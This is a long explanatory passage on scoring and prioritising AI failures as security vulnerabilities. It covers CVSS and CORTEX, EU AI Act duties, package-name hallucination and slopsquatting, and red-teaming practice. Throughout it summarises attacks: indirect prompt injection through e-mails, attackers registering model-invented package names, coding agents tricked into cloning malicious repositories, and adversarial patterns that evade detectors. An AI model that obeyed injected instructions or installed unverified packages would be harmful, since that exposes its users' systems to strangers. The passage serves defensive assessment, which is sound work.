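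Some researchers prefer a new score for AI. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that draws on more than 1,200 recorded incidents and sorts failures into 29 groups. It multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for the sensitivity of the context, the applicable regulation, technical exposure, the deployment and the risk that remains after safeguards. A simulation then estimates how much the score might vary, since models and their inputs change over time.

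CORTEX includes context in its main calculation, while the CVSS base score leaves it for a later step. Someone who knows the deployment still has to choose a value for each adjustment. CORTEX also covers more than security. Muhammad and colleagues want it to answer, for example, whether a chatbot that makes things up is more dangerous than a recommender system that has become less accurate, and neither failure needs an attacker.

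### Finding context in the code

Software that could supply the context would save much of this work. *CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that predicts the base metrics of version 3 from a program's code. The study concerns ordinary software, and by "context" it means the code around a flaw, not the deployment.

Their example is CVE-2020-21050, a memory error in a function of the Libsixel library that decodes GIF images. The function's code doesn't show where its input bytes come from, so an analyst who read only that function might rate the attack vector as local. But another function in the library, which eventually calls the decoder, has an option to skip the security check on an internet connection. This suggests that some versions fetch images from the web, and NVD lists the vector as network. In the estate agent's program, changing the vector from local to network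 would raise the score from 3.3 to 4.3.

CoSA first maps how the functions in a program call one another and discards those far from the flaw. A language model then searches the remaining functions for evidence about each metric and summarises it, and a smaller model predicts the metrics' values from the summaries. Jiang and colleagues report that CoSA's accuracy was 14.4 per cent higher than the best earlier method's, and that its macro-F1, a measure that gives rare severity levels as much weight as common ones, was 15.3 per cent higher. They used existing CVSS ratings as the correct answers, so the figures measure how well the tool agrees with earlier analysts, who may have been wrong.

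A similar tool might be useful for products that contain a model. It could determine from the code whether a classifier's output opens a door or only names a folder, which is part of what the five questions cover. It could not determine facts outside the code, such as whether the building has a porter or whether a casino lets its guests wear sunglasses.

### Owners who lower their own scores

Anyone who can adjust a score to fit a deployment can also lower it to avoid work. Suppose a taxi company runs self-driving cars with the gradient descent flaw. If the company rates its integrity and availability requirements as low, the score falls from 10.0 to 7.9, although nothing about the cars has changed. If it claims that its safeguards prevent any loss, the score falls to 0.

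FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the chosen values with it. A critic could then see that the taxi company had rated availability as unimportant, and ask why. But the values come without evidence, and the company can choose not to publish an environmental score.

Adjustments can also raise a score. FIRST's example is a function that normally requires high privileges but is open to everyone in one organisation's system. So the method is not biased towards low scores, but it gives a reluctant owner no reason to look for cases that would raise the score.

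The labels and defaults in version 4.0 are a better safeguard. If the company leaves out its environmental metrics, the calculation uses the most severe values, so the company has to make a specific claim to get a lower score. The label shows that the score includes such claims. The original base score remains available, and the company's adjustments do not affect anyone else's score. Without adjustments, the taxi company and the estate agent would both have to treat the flaw as a 10.0, and the estate agent would spend money on a misfiled photograph that she could have spent on a more serious problem.

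An honest owner may still score the flaw too low. In version 3.1, the security requirements reflect harm to the organisation and to people associated with it, such as employees and customers. The company could therefore follow the definitions exactly and leave out a pedestrian whom the taxi hits. Whoever reviews the score should ask who else could get hurt, and which tested safeguard justifies each value the company has lowered.

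## Judging a general-purpose model before its uses are known

So far each judgement has started from a known deployment, such as a door, a photo album or an e-mail assistant. A *general-purpose model* is released for many uses, most of which people other than its developer choose later. The developer can test the model for months, but it doesn't know who will supply the input, what the output will trigger or who could get hurt. A shop that builds an assistant on the model knows these things about its own product, but the shop didn't train the model and seldom has staff who could test it properly by attacking it.

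### The operating-envelope argument

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without first saying where it will operate. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions a system is designed to work in. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow.

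She also compares models to aircraft. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. A general-purpose model has so many applications, and therefore so many risks, that she considers an overall evaluation intractable. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because even a risk that several uses share can have different causes and consequences in each.

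Her assessment starts by describing the operating envelope: the application, the people involved, how harm could enter or spread, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. The assessor then looks for hazards within that envelope and multiplies the probability of each by its severity. Much of this overlaps with the five questions used earlier to trace a failure.

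Khlaaf writes mainly about safety, which she defines as preventing a system from harming its surroundings. She defines security as protecting a system from hostile surroundings. Her argument also applies to vulnerabilities, because a vulnerability violates a security policy, and nobody can state the security policy of a product that doesn't exist yet.

The comparison with aviation also supports some testing before a model's uses are known. Authorities certify aircraft engines separately from aircraft. An engine's certificate includes operating limits, and the aircraft's maker still has to show that the engine works safely in that aircraft. A developer could likewise publish what it has measured about a model, and under what conditions, without claiming that every product built on the model will be secure.

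### "AI safety is not a model property"

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing e-mail might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The e-mail looks like any other, and the harm is in the attachment, which the person requesting the e-mail need not show to the model. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing e-mails only by refusing to write e-mails at all. For this reason, they want most defences to be outside the model, such as scanners that check e-mails and lists of known malicious addresses. They also think testers should find out what new abilities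 a model gives attackers instead of asking whether anyone can misuse it, since someone always can.

The essay is mainly about users who misuse a model. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also applies to prompt injection, "though less strongly", but they don't analyse that case fully. One difference is that a person who wants a phishing e-mail hides the malicious part from the model, whereas an attacker who uses indirect prompt injection has to include the malicious text in the model's input. The model therefore has more of the information it needs to refuse.

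The developer of a general-purpose model may still not know some of the contexts in which it will be used. An employee might ask her assistant to do whatever her manager's latest e-mail says, and the assistant would then be right to follow the instructions in the e-mail. So the developer can't count every case of following e-mailed instructions as a failure, but can write test cases where doing so is clearly wrong. For example, a test could ask the model only to summarize an e-mail that contains an order to delete files.

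Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some exceptions. One is images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used. Another is the output of memorised copyrighted material. They also think it makes sense to study models directly to understand the harm from unreliable answers, and cite an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. That argument concerns where to put defences, not where to judge whether a failure is a vulnerability. A developer might learn a great deal about a failure by testing the model and still have to leave the repair to application builders, as was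 roughly the case with prompt injection.

### Reasons to judge in advance

Developers can often foresee the main uses of a model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, a language model trained to write programs. OpenAI assumed people would use Codex through a programming interface or GitHub's Copilot assistant. Because it was poorly understood how such models fail, OpenAI first measured what Codex could do. Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed every task on coordinating processes that run at the same time. OpenAI then considered what harm could follow, how likely and severe it would be, and whether it would fall mostly on one group of people.

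Khlaaf wrote a year later that it was unclear how to carry out this kind of assessment across many applications. But the Codex analysis did not need to cover them all, because it described a plausible range of uses and assessed the model within that range.

Some failures also recur in many uses. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's original paper on Codex, tests whether the model copies the quality of the code it is shown. Researchers wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 programming problems, put three of them before each new task, and compared the results with those after three correct examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Any product that shows Codex a company's existing code is likely to have this problem, whether the company makes games or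 payment systems.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company hosting a closed model can monitor queries and identify misuse afterwards, but no company can do this for copies on other people's computers. They recommend estimating the *marginal risk* of a release, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. In 2024 they considered this risk low for open models that help find software vulnerabilities and substantial for models that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The first estimate is now out of date, because models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Still, they made both estimates for broad classes of uses, without knowing any particular deployment.

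Finally, many deployers cannot do the testing themselves. The CAISI tests described earlier needed specialists to write attacks that the standard test lacked, and a company with two programmers is unlikely to employ any. It would also be wasteful for a thousand companies to repeat the same experiment on the same model.

### What can be known before release

A developer can measure how often a failure occurs, how much effort it takes to provoke, and whether the same attack works on other models. These measurements are more useful when combined with facts about a deployment.

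| Question | What the developer can find out | What only the deployment settles |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail? | The rate on a stated set of requests | The rate on this product's requests |
| How hard is it to provoke? | The time, money and access that testers needed | Whether attackers have that access and how often they can try |
| Does the attack carry over? | Results for several models | Which models and versions the product uses |
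| Who supplies input? | Likely sources in common uses | The actual sources |
| What does the output trigger? | Which tools the model can operate | Which tools it is allowed to operate, and what checks them |
| What is at stake? | Typical harms in common uses | The people, data and money within reach |

The developer can fill in the first three rows with experiments but can only guess at the last three. If it multiplies a measured failure rate by a guess about the stakes, the result may look as precise as the measurement, but it is no more reliable than the guess.

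A model's measured failure rate depends on the requests used in the test. For example, a company that tests a model only on polite office e-mails has not measured how the model handles abusive ones. A developer that publishes a failure rate should therefore also say what kind of requests it used.

### What results for separate uses tell a deployer

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card*, a document that describes the model's abilities and the tests they ran. Some now report prompt injection results by type of use instead of giving a single figure. Anthropic, for example, has reported separate results for coding, browsing and computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

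Reporting results separately for each use is useful because the same model can be much easier to attack in some uses than in others, as in the Gray Swan competition. A single average would be too high for one product and too low for another.

Suppose a model's card gives a success rate of 1 per cent for attacks in coding and 5 per cent in browsing. A shop wants to use the model to answer customers' e-mails, which is neither. Browsing is the closer match because strangers write both web pages and e-mails, so the shop should start from 5 per cent. It can also compare this figure with another model's result on the same test. But it cannot conclude that 5 per cent of malicious e-mails would succeed, because the test attacks were written for web pages and the harmful actions they aimed to cause may not be possible in the shop's product.

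The shop also needs to know how many attempts each attacker had and which safeguards were active. If the developer tested its own browser product, a separate classifier may have blocked some of the attacks. A shop that calls the model directly might not have that classifier.

A high attack success rate in the developer's test is more informative than a low one. If attacks often succeed there with all safeguards on, the shop should assume that they will work on its assistant until its own tests show otherwise. If they rarely succeed, the shop still has to allow for better attacks, like those in the CAISI tests.

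Khlaaf raises a related objection to the term "red teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to test whether it detects and responds to it. AI developers often use the term to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which she thinks is closer to boundary or stress testing. The shop cannot learn from such probing whether its staff would notice that an assistant had started sending customers' addresses to a stranger.

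### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this testing a legal duty. Providers of general-purpose models must generally document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Free open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless they pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

The Act presumes a *systemic risk* when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The definition covers harm that can spread widely, whether actual or reasonably foreseeable, to matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and document the tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's use. In addition, they must report serious incidents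 and protect the model against theft and attack.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It lists four risks that providers of models with systemic risk should always examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

These duties are based on the premise that a provider can foresee some harms without knowing each deployment, but they were written with large-scale harms in mind. A hidden instruction that makes one shop's assistant leak addresses would not normally be a systemic risk, though a failure shared by thousands of assistants might be. The provider must tell companies building on the model what tasks it is intended for and how to integrate it. The documentation of adversarial testing is meant for the authorities, so a provider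 could comply without telling the shop how often prompt injections succeed. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law, puts duties on whoever makes the finished product.

### Invented package names

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They also install *packages*, bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. This is normally a nuisance, because the installation fails and the programmer has to look for the right name. But an attacker who notices the invented name can register it and upload malicious code, which the next person who follows the same recommendation will install.

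This attack is unusual because the attacker sends nothing to the model or the victim. The model makes the mistake on its own, and the victim gets the code from the registry.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models make this mistake. The researchers took some coding requests from popular questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow and had a language model write the others from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 code samples in the two languages. The researchers collected package names from installation commands in the samples and asked each model which packages its code or the original task required. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on the two registries in January 2024.

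Of about 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7 per cent) did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2 per cent and open ones 21.7 per cent. The true rates may have been higher, because an invented name counted as real if somebody had already registered it.

The attack is practical only if a model repeats the names it invents. To check this, Spracklen and colleagues resubmitted 500 requests that had led to an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases and never in 39 per cent. An attacker can therefore ask ordinary programming questions and collect the names that recur. But 81 per cent of the invented names came from only one of the models, so an attacker would usually have to study the model that her victims use.

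Checking whether a package name is in the registry is not an adequate defence, because an attacker may already have registered it. Training one DeepSeek model further on valid answers lowered its rate of invented names from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but also lowered the share of standard programming tasks it solved from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent. Giving the same model a short list of relevant, real packages with each request instead lowered its rate of invented names only to 12.2 per cent.

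Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same requests to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the packages named did not exist. The lowest rate in the earlier study was also 3.6 per cent, so the best models had not improved, but DeepSeek's open model now did about as well as the commercial ones. There were 104 invented names common to all five models. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models, if the registry allowed the name.

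Not all open models have improved. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7 per cent for Python across eight models. One small model invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. Giving the models information about real packages reduced the average to 11.5 per cent, but some other methods raised it.

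These rates also depend on how researchers count. In that study, the average would have been 32.3 per cent if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python, and need no package, as invented. Churilov had to lower his earlier figures by about a fifth, mostly because he had counted correct module names as invented when they differed from their package names. A deployer comparing two models should use figures from the same study.

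All this can be known before anyone deploys a model. It does not show how many people will install malicious code. Write *n* for the number of requests, *h* for the share of answers that contain an invented package, *r* for the share of those whose invented name an attacker has registered, and *u* for the share of these that someone installs without an effective check. Then

expected malicious installations = n × h × r × u.

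Churilov found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a package in 2.75 per cent of its answers (*h*). Suppose that a company makes 100,000 requests a month, that attackers have registered the invented name in one of every 500 answers that contain one (*r*), and that programmers install one in ten of these packages (*u*). The company should expect 0.55 malicious installations a month, or about one every two months. If a program installs every package the model recommends, the figure is 5.5 a month. The model's developer can measure *h*, but *r* depends on attackers and registries, and *u* depends on the deployment.

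### What developers foresaw and what happened

Spracklen and colleagues trace the concern to 2021, when OpenAI considered whether Codex might recommend malicious packages or ones with misleadingly similar names, and judged the risk to be low. They say the assessment did not explicitly consider names that the model had invented.

The facts needed to predict the attack were available in 2021, because language models were known to make things up and anyone could register an unused package name. The developer could have measured how often Codex made up package names. But a low rating was easier to defend when a programmer read each suggestion and typed the installation command herself.

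By March 2024, Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso had tried the attack without harmful code, according to Root.cz's Czech article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. AI tools kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli, but no package had that name, so he registered an empty one. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and Alibaba copied the wrong installation command into the documentation of one of its projects. Download counts overstate the number of people involved because they include automated copying, but the Alibaba case shows that the name had spread beyond AI chats.

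In April 2025 Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called the attack "slopsquatting". In October 2025 the security company Koi described PhantomRaven, a malicious campaign on npm, and linked its package names to slopsquatting. Root.cz counts it among the first large campaigns in which researchers identified the pattern.

Invented package names can also spread without an attacker. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports on "react-codeshift", a name that a model apparently made by combining two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. A researcher at Aikido Security found it in AI-written instructions for coding agents. Copies of those instructions had spread the name to 237 GitHub repositories. He registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, and the package was then downloaded.

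Attackers have so far taken few of the available names. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. One of these packages had carried malware, which npm removed. He did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. However, the models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware, even though the registries had already removed the malicious code.

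Churilov had also published his list of shared names by mistake and left it online for six months. The published names did not attract noticeably more registrations than the others, but the comparison was so small that it could have detected only a large rise, from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

The 2024 warning correctly described how the attack would work, but the attack's eventual scale is still uncertain. The larger change since then is who installs the packages. Spracklen and colleagues assumed a programmer who trusts the model and does not check its recommendations. A coding agent can now choose, install and run a package without asking anyone. If the package name is unregistered, the agent gets an error and can correct itself, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and nothing seems wrong.

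*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses invented repositories instead of packages. Researchers asked coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf and Gemini CLI, to copy a repository from GitHub. The attack led to unauthorised use of the assistant's tools or ran the attacker's code in 20 to 65 per cent of evaluations, depending on the assistant.

An agent can cause this kind of harm even when the model did not invent the package name. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers found that some of the documentation websites publish for AI agents referred to packages nobody had registered. The researchers registered one of the names, and in less than an hour a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had contacted a server they controlled.

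Invented package names stayed at about 3.6 per cent of packages named between GPT-4 Turbo and the best models of 2026, so a developer who measured only that rate would have seen little change. But a suggestion in a chat window, which a programmer could ignore, had become a command that an agent would carry out. Although the models were no worse, the failure became a vulnerability in products whose owners did not want strangers' code on their machines.

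### When to judge again

A judgement about a model's failure should be revisited when a fact it relied on changes. For the coding assistant, the most important change was a new tool that let it run installation commands. A company that had accepted invented names in a chat window should have reconsidered them before adding that tool. The same applies to an e-mail summariser that gains the ability to send messages, even if its developers intend it to send only meeting invitations.

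New data can matter as much as a new tool. If the company lets its coding agent read documentation from other websites, the people who write those websites can influence what the agent installs. Connecting a folder of salaries to an assistant gives existing attackers something more valuable to steal, even though it adds no new ones.

New users can turn a harmless failure into a leak. An assistant that answers questions from a company's own staff may repeat internal prices without violating any policy. If the company opens the assistant to customers, the same answer reveals what other customers pay. New permissions have a similar effect. The hospital in the earlier example would have this problem if it gave another department access to its model.

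A deployer may also get a new model without asking for one. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 under a general name that DeepSeek keeps pointed at its current model. During the same period, the service returned the identifier of a later model, so he could not be sure which model had answered. A company that tested the old model would have had no reason to test again unless it recorded the identifier. A newer or larger model is not necessarily a safer replacement. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer packages than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of the names it invented were different from Sonnet's, so a list of dangerous names collected from one model would miss most of the other's.

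A review that takes place only before each new release would miss changes that happen outside the product. An attacker may register a name that models often invent, a registry may start to block such names, or a researcher may publish a better attack.

Under the EU's code of practice, providers of models with systemic risk should similarly update their risk reports when they have reason to think the original justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained tools, its use has changed materially or a serious incident has occurred. A provider can do this only if it hears about such changes, and many of them happen inside its customers' products.

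## Deciding where to search for vulnerabilities

One way to search for vulnerabilities is to start with a model, try anything that might make it fail, and consider the consequences later. Another is to start with a product, work out what must never happen there, and then look for ways to make it happen.

Critics of the first approach say it has limited value. Models fail on so many inputs that nobody can sort all the failures. Researchers also tend to compete on whatever they can count, so they may spend years refining attacks that no attacker would bother with. Some flaws are also in the software around the model, so searching the model alone won't find them.

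### The research on small image changes

By 2018 machine-learning researchers had published dozens of defences against slightly altered pictures, often citing security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which attackers these defences were meant to stop. They found that well over fifty recent papers used much the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may change it by no more than the small limit ε described earlier. The defence's score is the share of altered pictures that the model still classifies correctly.

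Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they can submit. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but his viewers won't mind if he crops the picture to get past a copyright filter. A spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which the attacker's change had to be undetectable. A subtle change might delay discovery, but an attacker who failed with one could try a cruder change.

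Many of the papers mentioned stop signs and self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

To show how little the usual score might mean, they tested the best defence for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken this defence under the usual rules. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit easy for a person to read. Fooling the model took a median of six attempts. When they instead changed only the background, the defence failed every time.

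Many of the defences reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, so an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong would succeed sooner against the defended model than against the original. The scores were unreliable even by their own rules, because other researchers had shown that 18 defences were weaker than reported.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites similar criticism of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its developer has forbidden. The critics say researchers value small gains in the success rate over the effect on people outside the laboratory, and don't consider whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search.

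### What Microsoft's testers look for first

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team searches for vulnerabilities, drawing on more than 80 operations that covered over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the breakdown as 45 per cent apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots. So about three quarters of the work concerned something built around a model.

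Their first lesson is to understand what the system can do and where people use it. The team starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the attacks that could cause it. Knowing what the system can do rules out some tests. For example, a small model may be unable to read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, in which case there is little point in testing whether it follows instructions hidden that way.

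Knowing where people use the system helps the team decide which failures to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare using a language model for creative writing with using the same model to summarise patients' records. A made-up detail is welcome in a short story, but in a summary of a patient's record it could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. A tester who didn't know where the model was used would have no reason to spend more time on invented drug allergies than on other invented details.

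Their second lesson is that an attacker doesn't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. They warn that attacks developed on a model alone may not work on the product, as with the traffic signs, and that testers who look only at the model miss flaws elsewhere. For example, prompting the model would not have revealed that one product, which used generative AI to process video, relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. By uploading a specially made file, an attacker could have made the server send requests on her behalf and perhaps reached the company's internal systems.

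The FFmpeg case is a good reason to search the whole system. It is a weaker reason to start from the product's use, because a routine scan for outdated components might have found the flaw without anyone asking what the product was for. The comparison between fiction and patients' records is a better reason to start from the product's use.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report lessons from experience. They did not test whether a model-first or a product-first search finds more vulnerabilities in the same products. They also worked for the company that made the products, so they presumably knew more about how those products worked than an outside researcher would.

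### A comparison with ordinary software

AI tools have made bugs in ordinary software much easier to find, so the people who handle those bugs now have a lot of experience with searches that find more than anyone can sort. The comparison with machine learning is limited, because a programmer can usually fix a bug by changing some code, while a model's failure may have no such fix.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVE records for 2025 and forecasts of between 50,000 and about 70,000 for 2026. Lindsey Cerkovnik, an official at CISA, the American agency that funds the CVE programme, said that some AI tools were helping to discover valid vulnerabilities while others were "perhaps finding things with less value".

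On 30 July 2026 the programme held an online forum on the subject, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The CVE Program (2026) reports that some participants had seen the number of reports rise tenfold or more, and that sorting them had become the main bottleneck. Obviously poor reports were becoming rarer, but this saved little time because a well-written report could still be wrong and took longer to dismiss. The organisers treated their poll as a trial run, so its results are only a rough guide.

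According to the notes, more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk, and exploitability, exposure and organisational context are increasingly important in deciding which ones need action. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security said that only a limited share of published CVEs become urgent for the software's users. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA suggested using context earlier, during the search. If an AI tool can read a project's documentation and security policy, it should report fewer false positives.

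The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover. A company has to assess whether a flaw is likely to matter in real configurations. If untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to security, the company should not assign an identifier, even if such an installation is technically possible.

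Suppose a museum's program for cataloguing pressed flowers crashes when it opens a damaged file. Someone could connect the program to a public website and let strangers upload files to it, but its maker doesn't support this and nobody does it, so the crash gets no identifier under the pilot's rule. The pilot's rule is nearly the opposite of the CVSS rule discussed earlier, which requires an analyst scoring a flaw to assume the configuration that makes it exploitable.

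The pilot also suggests questions for the companies to put to their own models, such as whether an environment where untrusted people could carry out the attack is "guaranteed or even likely". A model may lack information about how people have installed a program, and Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned at the forum that automated sorting can go wrong without any clear sign. The pilot requires human validation, but a person at an AI company may not know how the program has been installed either.

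### When fixing is quicker than judging

Chris Nims of the bank Capital One argued the opposite at the forum. He said engineers can take longer to work out whether a flaw is exploitable than to fix it. He described using AI to write the fixes. People review all of them, but about 80 per cent needed no changes. If fixes take so little work, it makes sense to fix a flaw without first checking whether it matters.

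This works well for the ordinary software in an AI product but much less well for the model. A team that finds an outdated copy of FFmpeg should probably update it. But Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner had defended it, and that nobody knew which lines of code to change to fix this. If each model received a CVE identifier for this, every machine-learning system would be released with an open vulnerability. They thought that might be useful as a warning, but it would not help anyone choose what to work on.

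If no fix exists for a failure, the owner has to change the product around the model, for instance by removing a tool or adding an approval step. Such changes make the product less useful, so she needs to know that the failure matters before she makes them.

### What a filter saves and what it misses

Suppose a company tests its e-mail assistant with an automated tool and gets 1,000 findings. All are real failures, but only 20 are vulnerabilities in this product. If an engineer needs two hours to check each finding, checking all of them takes 2,000 hours, or 100 hours per vulnerability.

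The company then tries filtering the findings by context. It discards any finding that needs input no outsider can supply, or that doesn't lead to anything the company has forbidden. This leaves 200 findings, including 18 of the 20 vulnerabilities.

| Findings checked | Hours | Vulnerabilities found | Hours per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| The 200 that the filter keeps | 400 | 18 | about 22 |
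| The 800 that it discards | 1,600 | 2 | 800 |

The filter saves 1,600 hours of an engineer's work but misses two vulnerabilities. Finding those two would take 800 hours each, or £48,000 each at £60 an hour. The filter is therefore not worth using if a missed vulnerability would, on average, do more than £48,000 of harm. A flaw that lets a stranger read every customer's e-mail could easily do more harm than that, but one that lets a stranger put a misleading line in a single summary probably would not.

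This assumes that the company has time to check everything. If it has only 400 hours, it can check 200 findings. A random 200 would include four vulnerabilities on average, compared with 18 in the 200 that the filter selects. With so little time, the company would miss fewer vulnerabilities by using the filter.

The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to apply the filter. If someone has to spend 84 minutes on each of the 1,000 findings to decide whether it is relevant, the time per vulnerability rises from 22 hours back to 100. This is the problem Nims described. If the engineers could fix each failure in half an hour, they could fix all 1,000 in 500 hours and miss no vulnerabilities. Even if the filter took no time, checking the remaining 200 findings and fixing the 18 vulnerabilities would take 409 hours, so filtering would save the company only 91 hours and leave two vulnerabilities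 in place.

In practice, the company would not know that it had missed two vulnerabilities. To test the filter, it would do better to run it on vulnerabilities already confirmed and count how many it discards than to check a sample of the 800 discarded findings. A random sample of 100 would include at least one of the two missed vulnerabilities only about 23 per cent of the time.

The missed vulnerabilities are also unlikely to be random, because a filter that considers one finding at a time is likely to discard weaknesses that matter more in combination. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys pointed out at the forum that a weakness can become more significant when combined with others. In SearchLeak, the attack on Copilot described earlier, each of the three flaws looked harmless on its own. The company should therefore keep the discarded findings and rerun the filter on them whenever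 it gives the assistant a new tool or finds that one of its safeguards has failed.

### The case for searching without a deployment

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 paper but added a reservation in a footnote. He thought that studying tiny changes could be useful basic research if it revealed something fundamental about how models fail, and that it might later matter for security.

The history that Gilmer and colleagues give offers some support for this. The researchers who first reported that tiny changes could mislead image classifiers had no security purpose. Others later showed that printed glasses could fool face recognition and that stickers could fool a car. The first group might never have looked if they had needed to name a threatened product first.

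The defences did less well. Goodfellow and others had proposed limiting the size of the change as an easily measured toy problem, hoping that its solutions would work more widely. Mostly they did not, because the best solutions trained the model on the measure itself. The early search without a deployment in mind revealed a new type of weakness, but years of competition over the same score added much less to security. This suggests moving the search to actual products once a type of weakness is well known.

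General tests are also useful for comparing models. A company choosing between two models has to run the same test on both, and Bullwinkel and colleagues regard such comparisons as a strength of benchmarks. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. The testers have to agree on what counts as success, which harmful requests to draw from, what the attacker knows and can do, and how to combine the results. If one tester gives the attacker ten attempts and counts the best, and another allows only one, the first will report a higher rate for the same model. So even a general comparison needs a threat model, though not a particular product.

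A failure may also become more important after someone finds it. Before coding agents commonly installed packages without asking, researchers had already measured how often models invent package names. Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from software that detects people in pictures. They concluded that at least two freely available models were vulnerable, including one that had been online since 2016. Anyone could have downloaded that model to count visitors to a park, where the T-shirt hardly matters. A company that later wants to use it to guard a warehouse can learn of the problem beforehand and consider infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed one.

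A search confined to today's products would probably have missed the T-shirt, since the researchers had no particular building in mind. But nobody can prepare for every possible use of every model, and an unsorted list of thousands of failures would not have helped the warehouse company much. The company benefited from a description of one type of failure, detailed enough to show which models had it.

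### Dividing the search between developer and deployer

The developer of a general-purpose model should look for types of failure that are likely to recur in many products, and measure how much effort each takes to provoke. It has the specialists and the access to the model's parameters to do this. Once it has established that a model follows hidden instructions, more examples are of little use unless they show that some defence has failed. The developer would do better to build a few typical products, such as an e-mail assistant and a coding agent, and attack those.

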